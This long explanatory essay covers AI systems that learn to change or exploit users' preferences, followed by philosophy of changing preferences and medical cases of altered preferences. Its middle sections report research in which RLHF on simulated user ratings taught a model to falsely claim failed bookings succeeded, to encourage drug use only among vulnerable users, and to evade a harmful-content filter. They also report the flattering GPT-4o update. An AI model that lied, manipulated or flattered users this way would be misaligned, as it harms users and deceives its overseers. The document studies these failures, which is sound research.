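Carroll and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, every optimal policy changes the person if the system plans far enough ahead. Their theorem covers deterministic settings with finitely many states and actions, where the person has two possible cognitive states. The person changes only if the system takes a particular action in a state it can reach, and the change is permanent. The result holds when each step is scored by the preferences the person has at that step, and some policy earns a higher long-run average score per step after the change than any policy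 could earn without it.

Training can reward changing someone because the system bears the loss from making the change once, while the benefit continues. If the system loses 500 points by changing someone and then gains 2 extra points a step, it makes up the loss after 250 steps. The theorem doesn't cover Bob, because he recovers when the system leaves him alone, but the arithmetic is much the same.

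The theorem doesn't imply that the influence is bad. A tutoring system that got a bored pupil to love chemistry could meet the same conditions. The theorem also concerns optimal policies, which real training may never find. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the standard method as maximizing reward while limiting how far the model departs from a fixed starting point. That limit should rule out some of the stranger strategies.

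An obvious remedy is to train systems that don't plan far ahead. A system that counted only the next two steps would leave the original Bob alone, because the benefit of changing him within those steps wouldn't outweigh the initial loss. A system also can't learn by trial and error to use a strategy that takes longer than the period its training covers. If developers score only single replies, for example, the model can't learn this way to spend a month winning someone over.

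But short-sighted training creates its own incentives. Suppose a website can show a reader either ordinary news or clickbait, and clickbait gets a better response at first but disillusions the reader with the site, so later recommendations do worse. A system that counts only the next click always chooses clickbait, while one that plans further ahead chooses news because keeping the reader's trust gains more than one extra click. If the second system knows which step is the last, it switches to clickbait there, since losing the reader's trust can no longer hurt its results. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer planning horizons.

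Optimizing over a longer horizon may then reward slower strategies, such as getting users addicted. Carroll and colleagues offer this as a hypothetical and say it is still unknown whether real recommender systems learn harmful long-term strategies.

No intermediate planning length is generally safe either. In one constructed example, leaving the person alone earns 1 point a step. Changing them loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by a point each step. Changing the person is the better policy only for a system that plans over 6 to 15 steps. A developer who saw the system behave well at 5 steps and at 20 could easily miss the problem.

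It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is planning. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose each video separately, based on how long it predicted the user's whole session would last. Carroll and colleagues show that if a company repeatedly retrains such a system on the results of its own recommendations, and the predictions are accurate enough, the system ends up with the same policy as one that plans over the whole session. By similar reasoning, a company that chooses between versions of an assistant by how many users return next month is, in effect, optimizing over a month, even if it trains each version on single replies.

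### Invented numbers and an imaginary baseline

Bob's scores are invented, and the result depends on them. If the changed Bob gave conspiracy theories 20 points instead of 100, changing him would score higher overall only from the thirteenth step. If he gave them 10 points, it never would. A critic can fairly object that nobody has a list of the cognitive states a real person could reach, the reward function for each, and the chances of moving between them.

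Carroll and colleagues reply that assuming all this knowledge strengthens their conclusion. If it is unclear what a system should aim for even when we know everything about how a person's preferences change, the difficulty doesn't come from our ignorance. This is a good reply about whose scores should count, but it doesn't establish how often real training rewards changing people, which depends on numbers that would have to be measured.

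The model's definition of influence is also hard to apply to an assistant, because it isn't clear what "doing nothing" would mean. A system influences someone if their cognitive state develops differently from how it would have if the system had always done nothing. An incentive to influence exists if every optimal policy has this effect, even as a side effect. Ruth's assistant could have refused to chat, chatted without the compliments, or never existed, and how much it changed her depends on which of these counts as doing nothing. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat one kind of content as the default and acknowledge that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

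They argue that the baseline is still useful for theoretical analysis, that other researchers have found ways to approximate it, and that developers should be especially cautious where it is hard to define. The advice to be cautious is sensible but doesn't specify what to measure. The objection is also weaker than it first appears, because although it makes influence hard to define, it doesn't change the totals in Bob's table, and training on those totals would favor the same actions whatever anyone called them.

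### An experiment with simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested whether training on users' ratings produces manipulation. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave the equivalent of a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained the model to make well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, then repeated the process with the new version. Each conversation had only one or two turns.

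In one setting, the user wanted to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad rating when told about it. The model learned to say the booking had gone through, or to question whether the trip was a good idea. In another setting, users in a therapy-style chat had a strong urge to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and the model learned to encourage them. It also learned to agree with users' political views, however extreme. These behaviors appeared within a few rounds of training.

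At first, every user in the therapy setting rewarded encouragement to take drugs, which is unrealistic. The researchers therefore reduced the share of such users to 2%. The model learned to encourage those users while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were no worse than before training, as one would expect if the bad behavior appears only with certain users and the tests don't include them.

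Critics pointed out that the model had been given descriptions of its users that labeled the vulnerable ones as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Carroll replied online that this was a poor design choice but doubted that it had helped the model. In follow-up experiments without the labels, models still identified the vulnerable users and learned the harmful behavior slightly faster. Carroll thinks this is because safety training makes a model more careful with users labeled gullible.

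Two remedies had limited success. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when they made up three-quarters of the data, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but none of the four versions worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned instead to talk people out of making them, which was harder for the filter to detect.

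In most of these cases, the model exploited desires users already had, such as an urge to take drugs, rather than changing what they wanted. The closest case to preference change was a fourth setting, where users were undecided about trying something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the dangers, and far more users went ahead. But the researchers had programmed these users to enjoy the experience and give better ratings afterwards, a setup they call unrealistic. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training can teach a model to win approval in ways that harm users, but weak evidence that it teaches models to change people's lasting preferences.

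Williams and colleagues also didn't confirm the theory's predictions about planning. They trained over as many as ten steps, which should have given manipulation more time to raise the reward, but found no significant increase in harmful behavior. They attribute this to unstable training, which is plausible but leaves the prediction untested.

Repeating the experiment with real people would be expensive and, in the therapy setting, hard to justify ethically. Williams and colleagues instead cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained with RLHF learned to mislead human raters. But micahcarroll later linked to a post, co-written with others, in which they ask whether that study's evidence is valid, so relying on it here would be unwise.

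### What happened when companies trained on users' reactions

The best-known real case is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Users complained that the model had become absurdly flattering, and OpenAI withdrew the update. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. The company thought this and other changes, such as better use of memory, might each have contributed. According to a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

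*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers found the updated model slightly "off", but that OpenAI launched it because users in a trial rated it well. A company that both trains and tests a model on people's approval is unlikely to notice when that approval has become a poor guide.

Other developers have run into milder versions of the problem. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a chatbot to earn "Love Reactions" from its users. Messages such as "bye, sending love!" had often received them, so the model began saying goodbye more. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% when the developers gave the signal moderate weight, and to 2.8% with more weight. The result is fairly harmless, but the model learned it the same way as the one that lied about bookings, by repeating whatever had earned a good reaction.

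*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which improves chatbots already in public use, uses predicted user reactions only as one of several scores for ranking possible replies, rather than training on them directly. It found that people often skip the thumbs up when a chatbot asks a clarifying question, and tend to give it at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common. A model trained on these reactions would learn to ask too few questions and flatter too much. Using paid raters doesn't remove the problem either, since *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that sycophancy increases significantly during RLHF.

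These reports show that ordinary commercial training can exploit people's reactions, which makes the theory more plausible, but none of them measured whether users' preferences changed. In a month-long trial, Kirk and colleagues found that a warmer assistant increases people's desire for AI companionship. If people who want more of an assistant also rate it more highly or use it more, training on ratings or use will favor warmth.

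OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The clickbait example suggests that this should reduce flattery that people soon tire of. But it also gives the system longer to gain reward from changing users, as in Bob's example, and Ruth might well report very high long-term satisfaction.

Measuring several behaviors at once may be more promising. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes predicting a range of user behaviors over several periods, instead of a single reaction, so that developers can detect when a model is exploiting one of them and reward or penalize each separately. Developers would still have to decide which behaviors to reward, including whether to reward or penalize the assistant when Ruth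 comes back every evening.

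## Which preferences should an assistant treat as authoritative?

Ruth now wants to come back to the assistant every evening, but six months ago she didn't want to spend her evenings this way. Whether developers should reward the assistant when she returns depends partly on whether they go by her earlier preference or her current one. The same difficulty arises without manipulation, as when Alice tells her assistant to refuse any request for unhealthy food and later asks it for a burger.

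Philosophers and economists worked on this problem long before AI assistants existed, mostly by asking how people should choose when the choice will change what they value. Each of their answers has a good argument behind it but gives a bad result in at least one case.

### Now, earlier or later

The simplest rule is to follow the preferences a person has at the moment. If Alice is hungry, nobody else seems entitled to overrule her, as an adult, about her own dinner. The rule is easy to apply because the assistant only has to ask her.

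An assistant that follows its user's preferences of the moment does badly with temptation. *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2021) gives the example of someone who has been working all morning and would like to spend five minutes on social media, but would rather not log on at all than stay for thirty. Once online, they will want to stay for thirty, and after logging off, they will wish they had left after five. The assistant would do what they wanted at every step, logging them on and letting them stay, and they would end up with the outcome they liked least both before and after.

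One solution is to bind oneself in advance, for instance by installing an app that ends the session after five minutes. Alice did much the same when she told her assistant to refuse her later requests. The case for following her earlier preferences is that she planned for this kind of evening and asked for help keeping to the plan.

But an assistant should not always hold people to their earlier plans. If it did, a plan Alice made at twenty would still determine her meals at seventy, and Pettigrew asks why "the dead hand of the past" should have so tight a grip. Binding people to a plan also removes an option, which many philosophers think reduces a person's autonomy. Alice's ban is an exercise of her autonomy if autonomy belongs to her as a whole person, but if it belongs to her as she is at each time, last month's Alice has restricted tonight's.

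Temptation differs from an ordinary change of mind because it passes. If Alice will be sorry tomorrow, her earlier and later preferences agree and only tonight's differs. If she has decided that she would rather enjoy her food than live to ninety, she won't return to her old view, and holding her to the ban would be disrespectful. The two requests for a burger may look identical when she makes them.

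An assistant should not always do what a person will be glad of afterwards, even though people often know more about an experience once they have had it. Elizabeth Harman calls relying on this later gladness "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning. It can help someone leave a warm sofa for a run on a winter night, but it fails in one of Harman's examples, which Pettigrew (2023) retells in *Nudging for changing selves*. Deborah wants a baby, but she has a virus that would give a child she conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, the virus will be gone and her child won't face that risk. If she conceives now, she will come to love that particular child and will prefer having had them to having had any other. She will then be glad she didn't wait, but that is a terrible reason to conceive now.

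Nobody set out to change Deborah. An assistant that aims for its user to be glad later has a further problem, because it can cause that gladness itself, as Alice's assistant did.

### As judged by themselves

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein faced a version of this problem when they defended nudges. A cafeteria that lists its healthy dishes first, for example, nudges customers towards them without removing any other dish. In their 2008 book *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein proposed that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves".

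As Pettigrew interprets the test, a nudge is legitimate if the customers would approve of it afterwards, given all the relevant evidence, enough time and rational thinking. Nobody has to ask them. They would have to be glad they were nudged, not only glad they ate the salad, so the test can protect someone who prefers to make their own mistakes.

Treating people's own judgments as authoritative is attractive because the chooser sets the standard. *As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein, 2025) connects this with the liberal political tradition. Deferring to people's judgments respects them, and it may also promote their welfare, because they are uniquely placed to know whether a choice has made them better off.

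Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, distinguishes three kinds of case. In the first, people already know what they want and the nudge helps them get it, as a clear sign helps a traveller find the right platform. In the second, people have a self-control problem and the nudge helps them overcome it. Testing whether people are better off by their own judgment works fairly well in these two cases. It works less well in the third, where people would be content with the results of either of two nudges, or where the nudge creates the preference they later use to judge it. Collins, in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes Sunstein's description of people who had no preference beforehand: "what they like is a product of the nudge".

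Pettigrew gives an extreme example. Someone is firmly opposed to adopting a child, and the government wears them down with subliminal messages and emotional blackmail. They adopt and come to love the child. When they learn what the government did, they are still glad it intervened. The nudge passes the test, despite seeming about as bad as a nudge can be. Paul and Sunstein accept that the test gives no unique answer for life-changing choices, since people may be happy whichever way they choose. They think comparing welfare might settle such cases, despite serious doubts about whether anyone can compare such different lives.

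Requiring approval both before and after the nudge would rule out the adoption campaign, because its target objected at the start, but it fails for another person Pettigrew describes. This person values life as a parent at 128 and life without children at 120. Becoming a parent would make them value their life far less in general, lowering those ratings to 12 and 8. They prefer parenthood both before and after, so the revised test would permit a nudge towards it, even though they would surely do better to stay child-free and put up with a slight regret.

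### Weighing present and future selves

In *Choosing for changing selves I*, Pettigrew discusses the decision whether to adopt, and his own solution treats a person as a collective of selves with different values. The self that makes a decision makes it for all of them, so it should average how much each self values the outcome, giving some selves more weight than others.

Suppose someone now values a child-free life at 12 and parenthood at 8. If they don't adopt, their values will stay the same, so a child-free life scores 12 whatever the weights. If they adopt, they will come to value parenthood at 128. Let *w* be the present self's share of the weight, with the rest going to the future self. The score for adopting is then

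8*w* + 128(1 − *w*) = 128 − 120*w*

Pettigrew gives the present self three-quarters of the weight. Adopting then scores 6 + 32 = 38 and not adopting scores 12, even though the person currently prefers not to adopt.

| Present self's share of the weight | Adopting | Staying child-free | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 68 | 12 | Adopting |
| 75% | 38 | 12 | Adopting |
| 95% | 14 | 12 | Adopting |
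| 98% | 10.4 | 12 | Staying child-free |
| 100% | 8 | 12 | Staying child-free |

The answer changes from adopting to staying child-free when the present self has about 97% of the weight. The threshold is so high because the future parent values parenthood at 128. If that value were only 16, the score for adopting would be 16 − 8*w*, and the answer would change at 50%. A present self with three-quarters of the weight would then stay child-free.

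The method also works for a person who would become an unhappy parent. With the same weights, parenthood scores 96 + 3 = 99 and a child-free life scores 120. This is an advantage over asking people twice, because the average reflects how much worse their life would seem to them, not only which option they would rank first.

Pettigrew largely lets people decide, within limits, how much weight to give their past, present and future selves. Every self should get some weight unless its values are morally abhorrent. A past self that made sacrifices may deserve extra weight, and people may give less to a future self they hardly recognize. For a nudge to be legitimate, the weighted scores must favor it both before and after the nudge, using the weights the person has at each time. Anyone who wants to nudge people must work out their weights from what they say and their past choices. Pettigrew admits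 that this is difficult, and some people have never settled on any weights.

An assistant can affect how strongly the future self feels, which creates another problem. If it could make Ruth devoted enough by next spring, the average would favor doing so. She could block this by giving her future self almost no weight, but then she would also have to ignore changes she might have welcomed.

Pettigrew accepts that with the numbers in the table, a government could legitimately nudge the person to adopt. But Pettigrew thinks it would be wrong to nudge someone toward adopting if they had never set any weights and would have chosen ones that favored staying child-free. The reason given is that governments, and perhaps other actors with great power over people's lives, shouldn't shape people's ends. A company whose assistant advises millions of people seems to be such an actor. However, this objection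 is about who does the influencing, and no choice of weights could express it.

### The poet who dislikes being a poet

An assistant can change people even when it aims to satisfy only the preferences they had at the start. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). This aim may seem safer than serving later preferences, since the assistant can create those.

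Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will dislike the life. An assistant that serves his initial preference will push him into poetry and keep him writing even after this changes what he wants. By his new standards, he loses 10 points with every further step. The assistant changes his preferences without trying to, because he can only become a poet by living a life that changes what he wants.

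Derek wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy, and that is a good reason to help him start. But it is a poor reason to press him to go on for thirty years after he has come to hate it, when a friend would let him stop.

Another candidate is the set of preferences the person would have had without the AI. The assistant can't manipulate this standard, because it depends on what would have happened without the assistant. An assistant that followed the preferences Ruth would have had without it would have no reason to make her fond of it. This standard also allows people to develop, unlike one based on their initial preferences.

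Derek's case is a problem for this view too. Without the assistant, he would have gone on wanting to be a poet, so the standard still favors pushing him into poetry. The standard also implies that a therapy chatbot achieved nothing if it helped someone question unhealthy patterns of thought that they would never have questioned on their own. And even without an AI, advertisers and flatterers would still have manipulated people's preferences.

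### Better-informed selves and second thoughts

If Alice orders soup because she wrongly thinks it is low in salt, a good assistant will give more weight to what she would want if she knew the truth. Some philosophers take this idea much further. Peter Railton proposed in the 1980s that what is good for a person is what a fully informed and fully rational version of that person would want them to want. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed "coherent extrapolated volition" as a goal for AI, meaning what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. He had humanity as a whole in mind, but the idea can also apply to one person.

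The argument for idealized preferences is that people make mistakes and don't want others to act on those mistakes. But nobody can consult the ideal person, so if an assistant refused Alice a burger because an ideal Alice wouldn't want it, nobody could ever prove the assistant wrong. Carroll and colleagues note that the philosopher Roderick Firth's ideal observer, an earlier relative of these proposals, would have to be omniscient.

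People may also lack definite preferences once their mistakes are corrected. Thaler and Sunstein judge nudges by people's "purified" preferences, the ones they would have without errors in reasoning. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, objects that this is inconsistent with behavioral economics, which found that people don't have a stable ranking of their options. If the order of the menu determines whether someone wants the salad, they may have no preference about it that is independent of the order.

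People also often disagree about what counts as a mistake. Suppose someone pays £140 a month into a pension and could pay £200, but cares much less about their retired self than about their present one. An economist who considers this preference irrational will remove it from the ideal version of the person and conclude that they "really" want to pay more. An economist who considers it a matter of taste will leave it in. Pettigrew thinks that a nudger should nearly always use the person's own view of what is rational, which keeps the idealization modest. The argument from mistakes is most convincing in a case like Alice's, where correcting her belief about the salt requires no theory of the ideal Alice.

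Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin instead looked for authority in the person's actual attitudes. People have higher-order preferences, which are preferences about their own wants. A smoker, for example, may crave a cigarette but wish they didn't. On this view, the higher-order preference should decide, so an assistant should help the smoker resist. The view is appealing because it relies on the person's own judgment. If Alice wishes she didn't want the burger, the assistant has a reason to remind her of her diet that doesn't depend on anyone else's view of burgers.

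However, the two kinds of preference can change together. Someone who is glad to be a person who puts friends first may adopt a child and become just as glad to be a person who puts the child first. The contented Alice wants burgers and has no wish to stop wanting them. Applying the rule to her requires deciding whether her earlier or later higher-order preferences count, which is the original question again. It also isn't obvious why the higher-order preference should take priority, since Alice's appetite may be more truly hers than a wish to be thin that she picked up from magazines.

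The rule may still work in many ordinary cases. Carroll and colleagues report that the economist David George defends it by arguing that most changes affect only what people want, not what they want to want. If so, higher-order preferences are a useful guide when someone is tempted. An assistant most needs a guide when an influence has changed the whole person, including what they want to want, and higher-order preferences are much less useful in those cases.

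### Eight targets and a veto

Most of the philosophical candidates have a counterpart among the eight targets that Carroll and colleagues compare.

| Target | Whose preferences score each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at that step | Can reward changing the person |
| Final | The person's at the end | Ignores objections from before the change |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Can lock people in, or push Derek into poetry |
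| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had at that step without the system | Gives up on improving people's preferences, and still fails Derek |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at that step, but the system may not alter how their preferences develop | Often leaves nothing to do |
| Myopic | The person's now, counting only the next step | Can favor clickbait |
| Privileged | One chosen set, such as an idealized person's | Somebody has to choose it |
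| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have, each with a veto | Often permits only inaction |

The last target relies on a condition that Carroll and colleagues call unambiguous desirability. A policy meets it if every preference the person could reach rates the policy at least as highly as doing nothing. In symbols,

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ

Here π is the system's policy, π_noop is the policy of always doing nothing, and Θ is the set of cognitive states the person could reach. EU_θ(π) is the total score π is expected to earn if the person in state θ scores every step. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that can't be improved for any state without making it worse for another, which is why the name includes "Pareto".

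The condition requires that every version of themselves the person might become would approve of a nudge, in addition to the person approving before and after it. It resembles a rule in economics that nobody should be worse off for having joined a deal. A major advantage is that developers don't have to decide which preferences are the real ones.

The drawback of giving a person's original preferences a veto is inaction. The original Bob scores being shown a conspiracy theory 110 points below being left alone, so his veto blocks it, however much the changed Bob would enjoy it. That is a good result, but the tired Diana can veto her AI trainer's nudge in the same way, even though she would be grateful for it an hour later.

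The vetoes also belong to people who may never exist. A preference counts as reachable if any policy could bring it about, including policies the system would never follow. Suppose Ben's assistant could turn him into someone who would hate to have seen the figures for his restaurant. That possible Ben could then veto showing the real Ben his figures. So the more ways a system has of changing people, the less it may do for them, and a sufficiently persuasive assistant might not be allowed to do anything. It makes some sense to be more cautious with a more persuasive system, but this is far too much caution.

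Carroll and colleagues work out the best policy for five examples under a target that gives every possible self a veto. In four of them, the target permits only the default action. In the fifth, a man drinks too little water by his own standards. The system makes him more anxious about dehydration, so he aims higher and ends up drinking the amount he originally wanted. The target permits this policy, but Carroll and colleagues describe that verdict as hard to assess. The veto therefore does not guarantee that the system will use decent methods.

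Carroll and colleagues conclude that developers must either add value only where it is unambiguous, which may mean doing very little, or make difficult judgments about which influence is acceptable. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves. This is a fair point, but friends, unlike many AI developers, seldom have a business interest in influencing each other.

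### The standards of a good assistant

Perhaps the search for authoritative preferences has failed because preferences are the wrong thing to look for. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, often in response to a particular situation. On this view, preferences are a poor substitute for the values behind them, and when they change or conflict, it is unclear what following them would mean. The paper proposes that AI systems instead meet the normative standards appropriate to their social roles. A tool with a narrow job should meet the standards of that job, and a general assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. Everyone with a stake should negotiate and agree on these standards.

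This explains some verdicts that we can't explain with the numbers. A personal trainer's job includes urging tired clients to exercise, and Diana presumably knew that when she started using one. Turning people into conspiracy theorists isn't part of recommending things to read. A good assistant would also stop pressing Derek to write, and would do so long before his initial preference required it.

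Alice's case is harder. Some people would say that a good assistant reminds her once of her earlier instruction and then orders the burger. Others would say that it refuses, because she told it to and it agreed. People can't use the ideal of a good assistant to choose between these answers until they specify what it requires, and to do that they would have to consider when an earlier instruction should bind a later self. This is the old question in an easier form, because people can agree on a public rule about advance instructions, and Alice can know the rule when she gives hers, without anyone deciding which Alice is the real one. The danger is that the companies that sell assistants will have the most influence over the negotiation.

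### Content and formation

Bob and Diana have identical numbers but seem to call for different treatment. Carroll and colleagues conclude that if a system might meet either of them, any rule based only on the mathematical structure will treat at least one of them wrongly. Any reason to treat them differently has to come from what their new preferences are for or from how they came to have them.

Judging preferences by their content is more direct. Exercise is good for Diana, and conspiracy theories are mostly false. But somebody has to decide which preferences are good, and few adults would want an assistant's makers to decide this for them. Pettigrew allows judging by content only when a self's values are morally abhorrent.

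Judging a preference by how it formed seems to avoid this. The philosopher Jon Elster described "adaptive preferences", which people form without intending to, like the fox in the fable who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. John Christman proposed that a desire is a person's own if they wouldn't have resisted its development had they paid attention to it, and if nothing was impairing their ability to reflect. Tom's taste for coffee probably fails Christman's test, since he would presumably have objected if he had noticed the campaign in his holiday tips. Kanwal and Tran apply a similar idea to AI. They want people's preferences to develop in ways that those people endorse on reflection, that are well grounded in knowledge, and that limit manipulation. Keswani and colleagues likewise distinguish adopting new values from arbitrary change.

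These tests can't rely only on the changed person's approval. Dworkin asks whether people endorse their ends after reflecting on how those ends were formed, and Pettigrew points out that the adoptive parent does. The tests also need to include what the person would have said about the method beforehand, or some standard for methods that doesn't depend on the person's approval. Not every unplanned adjustment is suspect. Someone who failed to become a dancer and grew to love teaching has adapted much as the fox did, and it would be insulting to treat their love of teaching as a defect.

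The two approaches lead to different judgments when a good preference has a bad history. Suppose Diana came to love running after her trainer lied to her that her heart was failing. Someone who judged only by content would not object, while someone who judged by formation would say that the trainer wronged her, which seems right. Conversely, a man may read honest advice about burgers, think it over, and still decide to eat one every day. His preference is bad for his heart but has a better history than Diana's.

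But it would be absurd for an assistant to refuse to plan Diana's runs because a lie got her started. How a preference was formed matters a great deal in judging whoever instilled it, and much less in deciding whether to serve it now. Tom should get his coffee if he asks for it, but the company that talked him into it can't defend what it did by pointing out that he enjoys it.

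## What do medical cases of altered preferences show?

Doctors have long faced a version of Alice's problem, because some illnesses and treatments change what patients want, and somebody still has to decide whether to treat those patients. The cases here involve brain electrodes, dementia and mania, which are all far more drastic influences than a conversation about burgers. But with electrodes, doctors can sometimes switch the influence off and ask the patient again, which nobody can do for Ruth.

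### Choosing with the device off

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes that pass a current through part of the brain, most often to treat movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease. *Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) describes a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's whose electrodes had been implanted three years earlier. The stimulation let him move fairly well but made him manic. He behaved chaotically, ran up serious debts and could no longer make competent decisions, and a mood stabilizer didn't help. When his doctors adjusted the stimulation, his judgment returned but he became bedridden, and no setting let him both think clearly and move well.

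One patient could live in a nursing home with a clear mind, or in a psychiatric ward with brain stimulation that let him move but made him manic. His doctors considered him competent only without the stimulation, so they let him decide in that state, and he chose the ward.

If they had followed what he said while manic, the treatment might have produced his approval of it, as the assistant produced Alice's. His actual choice doesn't have that problem, though it was still subject to other influences, since a man who can't get out of bed has a powerful reason to want to move. This is hardly an objection to his choice, because his immobility was real and he understood what he would give up to escape it.

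### Mr. B. and Johnny Cash

*A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a change in taste that nobody was trying to bring about. The patient, Mr. B., had lived with obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years. With stimulation and then therapy, his score on a standard scale fell from 33 (extremely severe) to 8 (mild). For decades he had listened to Dutch-language songs, the Beatles and, above all, the Rolling Stones. About six months after the operation, he heard "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. From then on he played almost nothing but Johnny Cash. Whenever the stimulators ran down, he ignored Cash and went back to his old favorites.

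The return of his old taste suggests that the stimulation caused the new one, though this is one patient and there was no controlled test. Mantione and colleagues suggest that the current may have changed how his brain's reward system responded to music. Or it may have made him more confident (he called himself "Mr. B. II"), and Cash's songs suited his new self-image.

Mr. B.'s taste with the device off isn't obviously more his own, since switching it off would presumably also bring back some of his anxiety. Nobody would propose withholding his records until the batteries ran out to find out what he really liked. Like Tom, he enjoys a taste he didn't choose. But his doctors weren't trying to sell him records, and he had agreed to a treatment meant to help him.

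### How often does this happen?

Doctors publish cases like these because they are unusual. In *Deflating the “DBS causes personality changes” bubble*, Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen reviewed more than 1,535 articles and objected that ethicists had come to treat such changes as established fact. In *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018) report that the review found only 12.5% of first-hand studies provided significant evidence of a link between stimulation and changes in personality, identity or the like. None of the eight studies that investigated such changes had a control group.

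Pugh and colleagues agree that the changes are relatively rare. They add that switching the device off often can't show why a change happened. If a patient's symptoms improve and their personality changes while the device is on, and both effects disappear when it is off, the current may have changed their personality directly, or they may have changed because they were less ill. They think the cause matters less than whether the change is good for the patient, and that seems right.

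The best evidence about unwanted changes comes from Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2024), in *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*. Before surgery, people with Parkinson's named the three personal characteristics they most feared losing, such as humor or kindness. The patients and their carers rated how strongly the patient showed each one before surgery and 6 and 12 months after it. On average, the ratings rose. Of the 49 patients, 23 reported a meaningful increase in at least one characteristic and four reported a meaningful decrease. The carers' ratings gave similar results.

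The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of this the stimulation caused. But the patients set the standard before anything had changed them, which is an advantage over asking them afterwards whether they are happy with who they are now. The method would miss any change that nobody had feared beforehand, such as a new passion for Johnny Cash's music.

Other results are less reassuring. *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* (2015) followed 40 patients. After three months, relatives reported that the patients were less inclined to think before acting. *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy* (Scharfenort, Hernström et al., 2025) still describes the effect on personality as unclear. The dramatic cases are therefore poor evidence that stimulation usually causes a conflict, though they are useful for seeing how doctors handle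 one.

### Two competent answers

The man with Parkinson's was competent in only one state, which made it fairly easy to decide which answer to follow. *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* (Meier and D'Sa, 2025) considers patients who are competent in both states but choose differently in each. Its fictional example is a woman with Parkinson's who develops bowel cancer. With her device on, her mood is low and she prefers a simple operation that would leave the cancer in place. With it off, she feels more confident and leans towards a more difficult operation that might remove it.

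Meier and D'Sa propose that doctors offer such patients the chance to decide in both states. They see five ways to proceed if the two answers differ.

| What the doctor could do | Attraction | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the answer from the patient's usual state | She will probably live with the result in that state | Her usual state may change |
| Follow the latest answer | She has had the most time to think | It may come from a state she is rarely in |
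| Follow the earliest answer | It often comes from her usual state | She has had the least time to think, and the law would have to change |
| Show her the reasons she gave in the other state and ask again | She can weigh both sets of reasons | It is slow, and she still has to judge from one state or the other |
| Redesign the treatments until her answers agree | The conflict disappears | She may end up with little real choice |

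They don't choose between these, and they note that the patient has no neutral state from which to judge, since she is always either under the influence of the stimulation or not. They add that current consent procedures largely ignore this problem. It matters for assistants because Ruth and Alice were competent before they changed and still are, while medicine has a settled answer mainly for people who have lost their competence. It offers much less guidance when a person is competent both before and after the change.

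### Margo's directive

Dementia changes people irreversibly. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin popularized the case of Margo, a woman with severe dementia who no longer recognizes her family but seems delighted with life. Dworkin imagines that, before she became ill, she signed an advance directive refusing life-saving treatment if she ever reached this state. She then catches pneumonia, which is easy to treat but will kill her if left untreated.

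Dworkin argued that Margo's doctors should let her die. In his view, people have "experiential" interests in enjoying themselves and "critical" interests in how their lives go as a whole, and the critical ones matter more. Margo's directive expressed her critical interests. *The problem of value change* (2024) describes a further argument, from autonomy. We let people smoke even when they know it is bad for them, so we must respect choices for some reason other than their good results. For Dworkin, the reason is that choosing lets people shape their lives according to their own character and convictions. Margo can no longer do this, so her earlier choice, made when she could, still has authority.

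The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that doctors should give priority to Margo as she is now. Someone who signs a directive while healthy may know little about what living with dementia is like, and may expect it to be worse than she would find it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes a related objection, that a decision made now can affect only Margo's present and future, so it is hard to see how interests she had only in the past can be relevant to it.

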